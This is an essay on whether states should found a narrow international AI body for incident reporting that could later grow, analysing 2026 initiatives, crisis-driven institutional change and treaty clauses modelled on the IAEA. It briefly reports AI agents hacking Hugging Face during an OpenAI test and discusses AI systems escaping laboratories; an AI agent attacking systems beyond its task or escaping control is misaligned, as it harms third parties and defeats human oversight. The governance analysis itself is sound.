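# Founding a narrow international AI body designed to grow after crises

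## International AI oversight in 2026 and what a narrow body would add

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly at home, although the effects of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, cross borders. The European Union (EU) applies its own AI law throughout its market. Apart from the EU, no international organization can inspect a company that builds frontier models or stop it from releasing one. By November 2026, states had set up looser arrangements: a network of national testing institutes, a scientific panel and a conference at the United Nations, and a communication line between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents. Many had also signed declarations in favour of doing more.

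Some advocates of stronger rules favour starting small. They want states to found an international body with a narrow mandate and no power to inspect or forbid. It would have a few tasks, such as receiving incident reports, and they expect later crises to enlarge it. Others favour holding out, which means refusing a weak body and pressing for strong international rules from the outset. Both camps want strong rules in the end, so they disagree mostly about how institutions grow, and whether a small body brings a large one closer or delays it.

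### How an international organization gets its powers

An international organization gets its powers from states, usually through a founding treaty that lists its tasks, its organs and its members' duties. Governments sign the treaty once negotiators agree on a text, but a signature usually only announces that a state intends to join. A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, and many constitutions require a vote in parliament to do so. The treaty binds its parties once it enters into force, usually after a minimum number of states have ratified it.

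They can also require that some ratifications come from particular states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its 1956 statute required ratification by eighteen states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The statute entered into force in July 1957.

From then on the parties are members. They meet in an assembly or a smaller council, vote on the budget and the programme, and employ a secretariat, the permanent staff that does the daily work. A state that has not ratified the treaty has no obligations to the organization, and the treaty binds companies only through the national law of member states. An AI organization without the United States and China therefore could not bind the home governments of most frontier developers.

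The UN General Assembly can create a body by resolution, without ratification, and heads of government can set one up by declaration. Such bodies can start work sooner than those created by treaty, but they cannot impose duties on anyone.

Powers also differ in how much a state gives up by accepting them. In the summer of 2026, as *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that the American developer OpenAI was running. Suppose a worldwide AI body had existed then. A body that collects reports would have received an account after the attack and could have warned its members, but it would have known only what the reporter told it. A body with inspectors could have sent them to see how OpenAI isolated its tests, and they could have found faults that nobody had reported. A body with the power to forbid could have ordered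 a halt to such tests. Reporting requires a state to share some information that it or its companies already hold. Inspection means letting foreign officials into commercially and militarily sensitive laboratories, and accepting a power to forbid means letting the body decide in the state's place.

### The institutions of 2026

Most of the technical work happens in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its Japanese counterpart, that test AI models and develop common methods for testing them. The network is not based on a treaty. Whether an institute can examine a model's internals depends on its own country's law or the developer's willingness to give it access.

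The UN General Assembly created two bodies by resolution in 2025. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses and publishes evidence. Its first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, covered AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI development, quotes the panel's warning that current safeguards are "unravelling". The panel has no right to demand data. In a post that Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reproduces, UN Secretary-General António Guterres could only encourage experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel.

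The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference open to all member states, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) covers that meeting and a conference in China the same summer. Participants generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluation beyond the national institutes and more data on how AI systems behave once people use them, but admitted that structural and timing obstacles make such data hard to collect. Companies hold much of this data, and a duty to report would be one way to obtain it. According to the same article, China wants to build an alternative institutional structure, so a new body might have a rival.

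The newest arrangement is between the United States and China. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue whose next round was due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel matters because these two states stay out of nearly all the other arrangements described below. By itself, it does little for the other states whose computer networks an escaped AI agent might reach.

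### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Four days before that announcement, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the proposal that comes closest to a new international organization at UN headquarters in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, launched with 22 names from twenty countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

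The leaders make three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross set levels of capability.

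Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison goes well beyond the text of the Call. The IAEA sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants, whereas the proposed institution could "enable" verification just by publishing methods for others to use. The Call does not bind its signatories or found an agency, and it leaves the thresholds blank. It also includes incident reporting in its demand on governments but not in its list of what the new institution would do. That is odd from the point of view of starting small, because incident reporting is more modest than the fairly ambitious tasks on the list.

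Developments since October lean towards the modest task. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reports that nine more countries signed soon after the launch, and that Stubb and Støre then hosted a virtual meeting of leaders on how to take the initiative forward. Wong wrote about it on 28 October, singling out incident reporting and pointing to international aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He suggested that interested countries could begin with a pilot programme to test ways of sharing such information securely, and use what they learn to "build confidence before moving towards a wider framework". Wong is arguing for a small start, though he expects growth to come from experience and trust and does not mention a crisis.

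Britain and France did not sign the Call at its launch, but they have moved closer to the initiative. On 12 November British and Norwegian ministers issued the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The statement, worded as cautiously as the Call, commits them to explore closer work between their testing institutes and to look for ways British and Norwegian initiatives can reinforce cooperation in multilateral forums.

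France produced a declaration of its own. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and the meeting ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories list the September Call among the efforts on which they build, and they name as urgent "tangible and immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments:

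- Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, using the institutes' network. It will cover malicious use (cyberattacks, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons) and loss of control.
- They will publish the results that are not sensitive, in a standard format, in one public repository.
- They will strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation.
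- Governments plan confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks.
- Developers will disclose known risks, give qualified outside experts access, and build in ways to shut their systems down.

The declaration is new because of who signed it. The signatories were ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, and only six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but did not sign. The United States did not sign either, though its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. China, Google and Meta are also missing. The French safety group CeSIA objects, with reason, that the declaration is too weak. It contains no shared limits on risk, and the French communiqué sets neither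 a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Libnanews also reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI at the forefront when his country presides over the G20 in 2027.

### The American-led forum

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a different design, a US-led AI governance body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. The body would reportedly work on safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information on risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments.

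OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the idea to the G7 summit in Évian in June. By then the proposed membership seemed narrower. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, spoke afterwards of a forum for "the different democratic countries" that might agree on standards and so secure continued access to frontier models. The week before, the Trump administration had shut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models over security concerns. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney once chaired. The Board, which has no founding treaty, agrees on standards for banks and other financial firms and leaves national authorities to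 turn them into law.

Altman described the bargain in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying the forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Nothing in the Finnish-Norwegian text has comparable force. A country that broke the forum's rules could lose access to leading American models, a penalty no UN body could threaten. But that power would belong to the American government and the companies, and it would have little effect on China, which has its own models. Also on 1 July, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society joined the standard-setting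 and the results were enforceable.

Two later texts narrow the proposal further. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published on 15 July, describes frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a federal standard and, after that, a US-led global framework. OpenAI's policy paper of 21 September asks the United States to lead work on technical standards, which national safety institutes and other technical bodies would draft. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the standards might cover how to measure capabilities, how to judge progress towards AI systems that carry out the research for their own successors, how humans should oversee such research, and how to report incidents, with common severity levels and reporting thresholds. OpenAI adds that the standards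 would not automatically create licensing, mandatory review before release or approval requirements. It names India, Japan, Britain and South Korea among its partner countries, and the reported list does not include China.

The forum lacks its leader. On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman asked the Security Council for international cooperation the next day, and in November his company signed the Paris Call, but the US government did not.

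### What a narrow body would add

Incident reporting is the only task common to all these plans. The September Call, the Paris Call and OpenAI's standards all include it, and the channel between Washington and Beijing exists for it. A body founded to receive incident reports would therefore ask governments for something many of them have already endorsed on paper.

A narrow body would first add a single definition of an incident. OpenAI itself argues that differing definitions and reporting requirements make it harder for countries to compare risks and respond to threats that cross borders. Someone has to write the common scale, apply it to doubtful cases and revise it as systems change. This is ordinary work for a secretariat, but a declaration has no staff to do it. A body could also hold reports in confidence, which matters most for the near misses that interest Wong, since a company or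 government has little reason to publicize a failure that hurt nobody.

A treaty would make reporting a duty that members owe one another, whereas the Paris signatories have only promised to strengthen it. The duty would be hard to enforce, because a body without inspectors could not tell whether incidents were being concealed unless a victim, a whistleblower or another government spoke up. However, Britain, France and the other members could make reporting a condition for selling AI services in their markets, which would cover American developers even if the US government stayed out. Aguirre wants countries to go much further and exclude any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

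Finally, a narrow body would add a standing organization with members, a budget, a staff and a procedure for changing its own tasks. The Paris Call is only a text, so governments that wanted to respond to a disaster through it would have to rewrite it and collect new signatures. With a standing body, they could meet and vote to expand its mandate, provided that its founders had written rules for doing so and that the states that matter had joined.

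## The argument for starting small, premise by premise

The case for founding such a body now and letting crises enlarge it rests on six premises:

1. States cannot agree on a strong body now.
2. They can agree on a weak one.
3. An AI incident that states survive and recognize for what it is, a warning shot, will come before any irreversible one.
4. Such an incident will make states willing to act.
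5. An existing body will turn that willingness into powers faster than states could by improvising.
6. The weak body will not itself make strong rules less likely.

If states could agree on strong rules today, there would be no need to start with a weak body. The premises about incidents must all hold, because a crisis does not help an existing body if it leaves states unwilling to act, and nobody learns from it if no one is left able to respond. Few writers defend every premise. Two prominent proposals for an early international body do not rely on a crisis, and the researchers who expect most from a crisis recommend other kinds of preparation.

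### What states would agree to now

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, makes the fullest case that strong rules are out of reach. It attributes this to the main players' interests, not a lack of foresight. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its training processes. Smaller economies want the technology and fear losing access to it. Regulators also have much less money than the companies. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while a December 2025 estimate put the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at $527 billion.

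Wilkinson and colleagues published in March 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Washington announced its incident channel with Beijing. The channel suggests that the two powers can agree on something small. But it gives no foreigner access to a model, and three days before the announcement Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. So the premise looks sound for a strong body that includes both powers. It is weaker for strong rules among willing states, which could, without asking Washington or Beijing, close their markets to companies that refuse inspection.

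The argument also assumes that states could at least found a weak body. Wilkinson and colleagues allow that limited coordination is possible in narrow domains, and the declarations of autumn 2026 all favour incident reporting. But a secretariat, unlike a declaration, needs a budget. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, recalls that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI at the time. The September Call asks states only to explore an institution, and Wong's pilot programme is a suggestion, so this premise is still a forecast.

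It also depends on how weak the body is. In September 2024, computer scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met governance experts in Venice as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes an international body that would bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that states adopt a "minimal set" of measures, including model registration, disclosure, and tripwires, which are warning signs fixed in advance that call for a response. Over time, the body could also set standards for verifying whether states enforce their own safety rules, and states could back those standards by shutting non-compliant companies out of their markets.

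Even the first stage, which looks small, goes well beyond a narrow mandate, because a body that ensures adoption must check on its members. The statement also does not tie the body's growth to a crisis. The body would take on verification as the methods matured, and the signatories want governments and philanthropists to fund research into verification so that states can later check one another's claims without exposing secrets. They ask for emergency plans now because they think a catastrophe could come at any time.

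Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want a lighter agency. They wrote in July, the week the UN's Global Dialogue first met. Their agency would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their regulators, and offer a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. They argue that a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies could begin without a universal treaty, and that "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis". They have in mind middle powers such as Britain, France, Singapore, India and Japan. They regard the United States and China as indispensable in the long run but would not let either delay the start.

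Chesterman and Hall expect the agency to build legitimacy as it works. They mention a crisis mainly as something to avoid, and write that if governments wait for one before building serious institutions, "we will already have failed". Their plan does not need a crisis, but they have to explain why the United States and China would later accept an agency they had no part in founding. Legitimacy alone might not persuade the two countries, and advocates of starting small rely on a crisis to do so.

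### From a warning shot to new powers

Nobody has shown that a survivable incident will come first. Wilkinson and colleagues list the crises they consider most likely, but the list gives no reason to expect the milder ones first. Governments could still meet and negotiate after many of these crises, such as a failure of several AI providers at once or the collapse of a power grid that AI controls. But the list also includes engineered pathogens that overwhelm health systems around the world and AI-assisted coups that topple governments. A coup could remove the people who were supposed to cooperate afterwards.

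States must also recognize the event. The WannaCry ransomware, which infected more than 200,000 computers in about a hundred countries within a day in May 2017, was easy to understand because it exploited a known flaw for which Microsoft had already released a patch. But private companies hold most of the evidence about how AI systems fail, and Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments now share enough trusted sources to agree on what happened when one does. A small body could help before any crisis, because its regular reports would give members a common record to compare with the company's account.

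The argument also assumes that states would act after a crisis. Chesterman thinks major change in international institutions "requires crisis", and cites the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. But the argument for starting small depends on a crisis probably being sufficient as well as necessary. Chesterman's own example of climate change counts against this, since governments still struggle to respond even though scientists largely agree about the danger. Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises do not reliably produce good governance but often produce "governance of some kind", and that the opportunity passes as attention moves on and interests regroup.

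They trace the outcome to four conditions. Leaders have to present the event as a shared danger rather than an isolated failure. Someone must have accepted authority to decide quickly. There must be procedures for putting decisions into effect, and the main players' interests must align well enough for the reforms to last. The number of deaths alone does not determine the outcome. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, and estimates of total excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million, yet governments mostly acted separately. In 2008, banks failed across the major economies at the same time, so each government had its own reason to cooperate. An AI incident that badly hurt only one great power might instead tempt its rival to press ahead.

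The premise that an existing body speeds up the response to a crisis has better support. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states negotiated new safety agreements at the IAEA, which already existed. After the financial crisis, governments worked through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, and turned the modest Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. After WannaCry, Britain reformed its own crisis response but little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues say was because no institution had jurisdiction.

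COVID-19 fits the argument poorly. The World Health Organization (WHO) already existed, and it convened an emergency committee, declared an emergency in January 2020 and issued a response plan, but governments still managed the pandemic nationally. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three main cases (the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19) because the responses differed, so the cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. The Financial Stability Forum is probably the closest parallel to a narrow AI body, and it did grow after a crisis. But the Board it became still has no treaty and is far from being an inspectorate.

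A reader could accept all this and still not want a new organization. In their summary, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments give national AI institutes formal duties in a crisis, build diplomatic back-channels, and prepare shelf-ready protocols, which are agreements drafted in advance so that states can adopt them quickly. The summary does not list a new international agency among its recommendations. Advocates of starting small therefore need to show that a standing body with a narrow mandate would do better than stronger national institutes and a treaty text drafted in advance. The main advantage of a standing body is that its members already have a duty to one another and a place to vote.

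### The case for holding out

People holding out for strong rules can agree that states will not accept them this year and still dispute that the answer is to start small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, rejects smaller steps. Its view makes most sense if the first unmistakable disaster may also leave no chance to respond. In that case, a body designed to grow after crises would never grow, and only rules already in force could help.

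Someone who expects warning shots could also reasonably hold out for a stronger body if they think a weak one would waste the warnings. Ministers could falsely reassure voters that joining the weak body had dealt with the problem. Researchers have run experiments on related effects, testing whether small remedies reduce support for large ones. Governments opposed to strong rules could support the weak body to keep anything stronger off the agenda, and campaigners would spend years defending its budget. A weak initial design may also be hard to change. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that UN talks by consensus risk settling on the lowest common denominator, and a body founded on such terms might give its most reluctant members a veto over any later change.

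Refusing a weak body preserves pressure for strong rules, but that pressure matters only if it can eventually get Washington and Beijing to accept them. If only a disaster can do that, those who hold out are also waiting for a disaster, and they will have no institution in place when it comes. They have to believe that argument, public alarm or a change of leadership could bring strong rules without a disaster, and that a weak body would make this less likely.

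### Small steps and shallow agreements in political science

Climate policy scholars have debated the same choice for longer, since governments there also face a large danger and resist large commitments. Urpelainen (2013), in *A model of dynamic climate governance*, starts from the premise that present politics do not allow an immediate solution to global warming. He proposes a series of feasible "small wins" guided by a "big dream" of a comprehensive future regime. The small wins are meant to build technological and political potential, so that states can later accept commitments they now refuse. He applies the idea to technology agreements and to climate finance for poorer countries.

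By that standard, a narrow AI body's incident reporting would succeed if the reports trained a competent staff and gave governments evidence that changed their minds about risk, but not if companies sent in trivial reports that nobody read. Urpelainen's mechanism does not need a catastrophe, so it fits the Venice proposal better than it fits starting small.

Hale (2018) uses the term "catalytic" for institutions such as the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, under which states set their own pledges and periodically renew them. He suggests that the approach may work for other problems with a similar structure. AI may fit only partly. Countries that install solar panels help make panels cheaper for everyone, and countries that develop good safety tests may likewise make testing cheaper. But a country that slows its most advanced AI work does not make it easier for its rivals to slow down,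 and may make racing ahead more attractive to them.

Starting small may also work by building trust. According to Climate Central, a paper by the political scientist David Victor and a co-author argues that states build trust by taking small steps towards deeper cuts in emissions. If the same holds for AI, members that had honestly reported their failures for some years would be more willing to accept inspectors.

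Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give a reason for doubt in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that future cooperation would need little enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept the finding but reject the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes in two districts' concerts. Orchestras in her own district have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes than the others, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces.

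They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, the extent to which states must depart from what they would have done without it, and they argue that most treaties are shallow. To show why depth matters, they model two countries that each set tariffs and would each gain, in the short run, by breaking a deal to lower them. If one country breaks the deal, the other punishes it by abandoning the deal for a time. Starting from tariffs of 100 percent, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent reduction. Deeper reductions need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the deal. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the numbers chosen for the model, but the general result, that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, is plausible.

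For an AI body, this means that a good record on easy duties predicts little about compliance with harder ones. A state that faithfully reports incidents gives up some information and some pride, but a state that obeys a limit on training gives up what it may regard as a decisive lead over a rival. Trust built by small steps would then not be enough to support strong rules. The argument does not rule out growth, but it suggests that members would have to add penalties, such as exclusion from their markets, at the same time as they added duties. It is also limited to treaties that restrain something states gain by doing, and sharing warnings about an escaped AI agent may be in everyone's interest from the start.

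*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three authors, turns to growth in membership. It offers a rational explanation for why many international organizations begin with far fewer states than their designers eventually hope to include. Suppose members decide their common duties by majority vote. If every state joins at the outset, the reluctant ones weaken the duties. If only the keenest states found the body, they can set demanding duties first and later admit others that accept them. Gilligan (2004) doubts that the big post-war institutions grew in this selective way. The main trade agreement, the GATT, admitted India in 1948 although India was among the most protectionist states, and former colonies of its members joined almost automatically. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with thirty-nine members, and its framers wanted as many as possible.

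"Small" can therefore mean few members with heavy duties or many members with light ones. Chesterman notes that human rights norms spread the second way, with broad participation before deep obligations. Advocates of starting small usually propose light duties too, as do Chesterman and Hall for their coalition. Those holding out for strong rules might find a club of committed states with inspectors much easier to accept, since it would have such rules from its first day, but it would leave out the home governments of the most important developers.

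### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula shows what the two camps are disputing. The numbers in it are invented, and they estimate nothing. Let *s* be the chance that states agree on strong rules in time without any incident. Let *q* be the chance that, if they have not agreed, a usable warning shot comes before an irreversible disaster. Let *a* be the chance that the warning shot then yields strong rules. The total chance of strong rules in time is

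*s* + (1 − *s*) · *q* · *a*.

Suppose that, without an incident, holding out for a stronger body is more likely to lead to agreement, because there is no weak body to reduce the pressure to agree. Suppose also that starting small makes better use of a warning shot.

| | *s* | *a* | Total if *q* = 0.5 | Total if *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding out | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.118 |
| Starting small | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.256 | 0.107 |

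If *q*, the chance of a warning shot, is 0.5, starting small gives 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.256 and does clearly better than holding out. If *q* is 0.1, holding out does slightly better. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.16. Starting small is 0.03 worse when *q* is zero, and gains about 0.019 on holding out for each additional 0.1 of *q*.

The break-even point depends heavily on *a*. If the weak body raises *a* only from 0.2 to 0.25, the chance of a warning shot must reach about 0.57 before starting small does as well as holding out. If the body does not raise *a*, starting small does worse at every value of *q*. If the body does not reduce *s*, starting small does better whenever it raises *a* and a warning shot is possible. So someone can think a warning shot quite likely and still hold out if they doubt the body would make good use of it.

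The legal and financial devices in the next six sections, from enabling clauses to voting rules, mainly affect *a*, because they determine how easily members can enlarge the body once they want to. The record of past crises and of the 2026 incidents is also relevant to *a*. False reassurance would reduce *s*, and it could also reduce *a* if governments responded to a disaster by pointing to the body they already had. The speed and finality of possible catastrophes affect *q*. The formula gives both strategies the same *q*, which may understate the value of starting small, since a body that collects reports of near misses could reveal a warning shot that would otherwise have stayed inside a company.

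## Founding tasks and clauses that allow later growth

Governments that want to enlarge a small body after a crisis need legal authority to do it. The quickest source is an enabling clause in the founding treaty, which gives the body a power it can use only after a later event, such as a request from a state. Members don't have to reopen the treaty, because they accepted the power when they ratified it.

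An amendment, by contrast, changes the founding treaty itself. Under the Statute of the IAEA, two-thirds of the members voting at its General Conference must approve an amendment, and two-thirds of all members, now more than a hundred countries, must then accept it under their own constitutions. The amendment then binds every member, though a member unwilling to accept it may withdraw.

A protocol is a further treaty linked to the founding treaty, and it normally binds only the states that ratify it. An implied power is one that the founding treaty does not state, but that the organization claims or a court infers on the ground that the organization could not do its job without it.

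### The clause behind nuclear inspections

The IAEA's founders expected the agency to supply nuclear material and equipment itself. The first half of Article III.A.5 of the Statute therefore authorizes it to apply safeguards, meaning checks against military use, to whatever it supplies. The second half lets it apply them even where it has supplied nothing, either to an agreement between states "at the request of the parties" or to any of a state's own nuclear activities if that state asks.

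Other articles made this power usable. Once the parties have asked, Article XII lets the agency examine the design of reactors, require operating records, and send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material. It also requires the agency to recruit inspectors as necessary. Article XIV includes the cost of these safeguards in the expenses that all members share. So by 1956, before negotiating any safeguards agreements, governments had settled what inspectors could do and who would pay them.

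The largest of those agreements was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material with the agency, according to an IAEA booklet on strengthening safeguards. States negotiated these agreements from model provisions that the agency's Board of Governors had approved. Iran's agreement entered into force in May 1974.

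The IAEA took on inspections in most of the world without amending its Statute to do so. An agreement with European Community states, which the contract database Law Insider reproduces, cites Article III.A.5 as the agency's legal authority. The IAEA's own description of its safeguards system, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints in a briefing book, cites the same article.

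Because of the clause, reluctant members could not block the new task by refusing to accept an amendment, but each inspected state still had to ratify the NPT and then conclude its own agreement. The NPT entered into force nearly thirteen years after the Statute. When the agency later sought wider access, it again needed each state's consent, given in agreements based on its 1997 Model Additional Protocol.

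The NPT also put the duty on weaker states. In 1967, Japan and the European Community states without nuclear weapons opposed a safeguards provision that applied only to countries like them, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. That dispute led to an agreement, in force from December 1980, under which the United States accepted safeguards on its own territory. With AI, by contrast, the duty would fall mainly on the United States and China, which have the most to inspect and are the hardest to pressure.

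An AI treaty could copy Article III.A.5 of the IAEA's statute by authorizing its body to verify any agreement on AI when the parties ask, and any AI activity in a state when that state asks. If Washington and Beijing later agreed to limit some dangerous kind of training, they could have an existing staff check compliance. If the treaty kept the IAEA's wording, they might not even have to join the body, because Article III.A.5 refers to "a State," while many other parts of the statute refer to a "member."

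Governments can accept such a clause fairly easily because it commits them to nothing until they ask for something. The same feature makes it weak after a disaster. If an AI system escapes from a laboratory and the government of that country does not want foreigners inside, it can choose not to ask. Other states would then need some way to persuade it, such as closing their markets to the company that runs the laboratory.

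Article XX has a smaller provision that would suit AI even better. It lists the materials the agency controls, then adds such others "as the Board of Governors shall from time to time determine". A similar phrase in an AI treaty would let members widen the definition of an incident, or of a model the treaty covers, by a vote of their council. Without such a phrase, the body could end up collecting reports on a kind of system that developers had stopped building.

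### Powers that a court may infer

If the founders leave out an enabling clause, the body can argue that its existing tasks imply a new one. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, accepted such an argument in *Reparation for Injuries* (1949). The UN had asked whether it could claim compensation from a state for harm to its agents, a power its Charter does not mention. The Court held that it could, because an organization also has powers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

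The limit became clear in the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). In 1993, the WHO's assembly had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The WHO is a specialized agency, an autonomous organization linked to the UN, and such agencies may ask the Court only legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities.

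The International Court of Justice declined to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be legal, even though the last of the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution is "generally to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization". The Court reasoned that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take preventive measures, but that those effects would be the same whether the use was legal or illegal, so the organization's work did not depend on the answer. Under what the Court calls the principle of speciality, an international organization has only the powers that its founders gave it for particular purposes, unlike a state, which has general competence. The Court added that the use of force and disarmament are matters for the UN itself.

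The opinion also bears on how a small body might grow through votes and practice. The WHO's assembly had adopted its request by the required majority, but the Court held that following the correct procedure could not give the organization a power it lacked. An organization's practice can help interpret its constitution if it shows that the members agree, but the judges found no such agreement in a single resolution that some members had opposed. Governments had also disagreed sharply about agencies' powers. According to *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, an analysis of the case, some argued that agencies may do only what their founding texts state, plus whatever is absolutely necessary to do it.

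An AI body founded to receive incident reports could therefore probably prescribe a form, ask follow-up questions and keep answers confidential, since reporting would work badly otherwise. It would have great difficulty claiming an implied right to enter laboratories, because it can receive reports without visiting them. A general clause about taking all necessary action to keep AI safe would not help much. If the body became a specialized agency, military AI would probably be outside its competence too. The Court's advisory opinions do not bind governments, but a government that wanted to refuse inspectors would cite this one.

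### Framework conventions

Drafters who cannot agree on specific powers can agree on a procedure for adding them. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) defines a framework convention as one in which states first accept general duties, and later protocols specify those duties and the means of carrying them out. The convention sets objectives and broad commitments, which are binding even though they are vague. It usually also creates a conference of the parties and a secretariat to keep negotiations going. The conference can propose protocols but cannot impose them.

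Villalobos and Maas think such a convention may be the most tractable option for AI. They worried in 2024 that the United States and its allies would write a treaty on model safety with light duties, while China led Global South countries towards a separate one on sharing benefits. A single convention with loose commitments on both subjects might keep the two groups together. It would also let governments put off detailed rules until they understood the technology better. A hasty treaty could lock in poor rules for decades, because states rarely manage to amend multilateral treaties.

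The evidence on how long protocols take to follow a framework convention is discouraging. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity entered into force ten and twenty-one years after it. Of these examples, only the Montreal Protocol on ozone followed its parent convention within months. A likely reason, according to the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, is that states resort to a framework because they are deadlocked, and they are still deadlocked when they turn to the protocols. Meanwhile, a reluctant government can do the minimum and say it has complied. Scholars call the worst cases "empty institutions", bodies that exist but do next to nothing.

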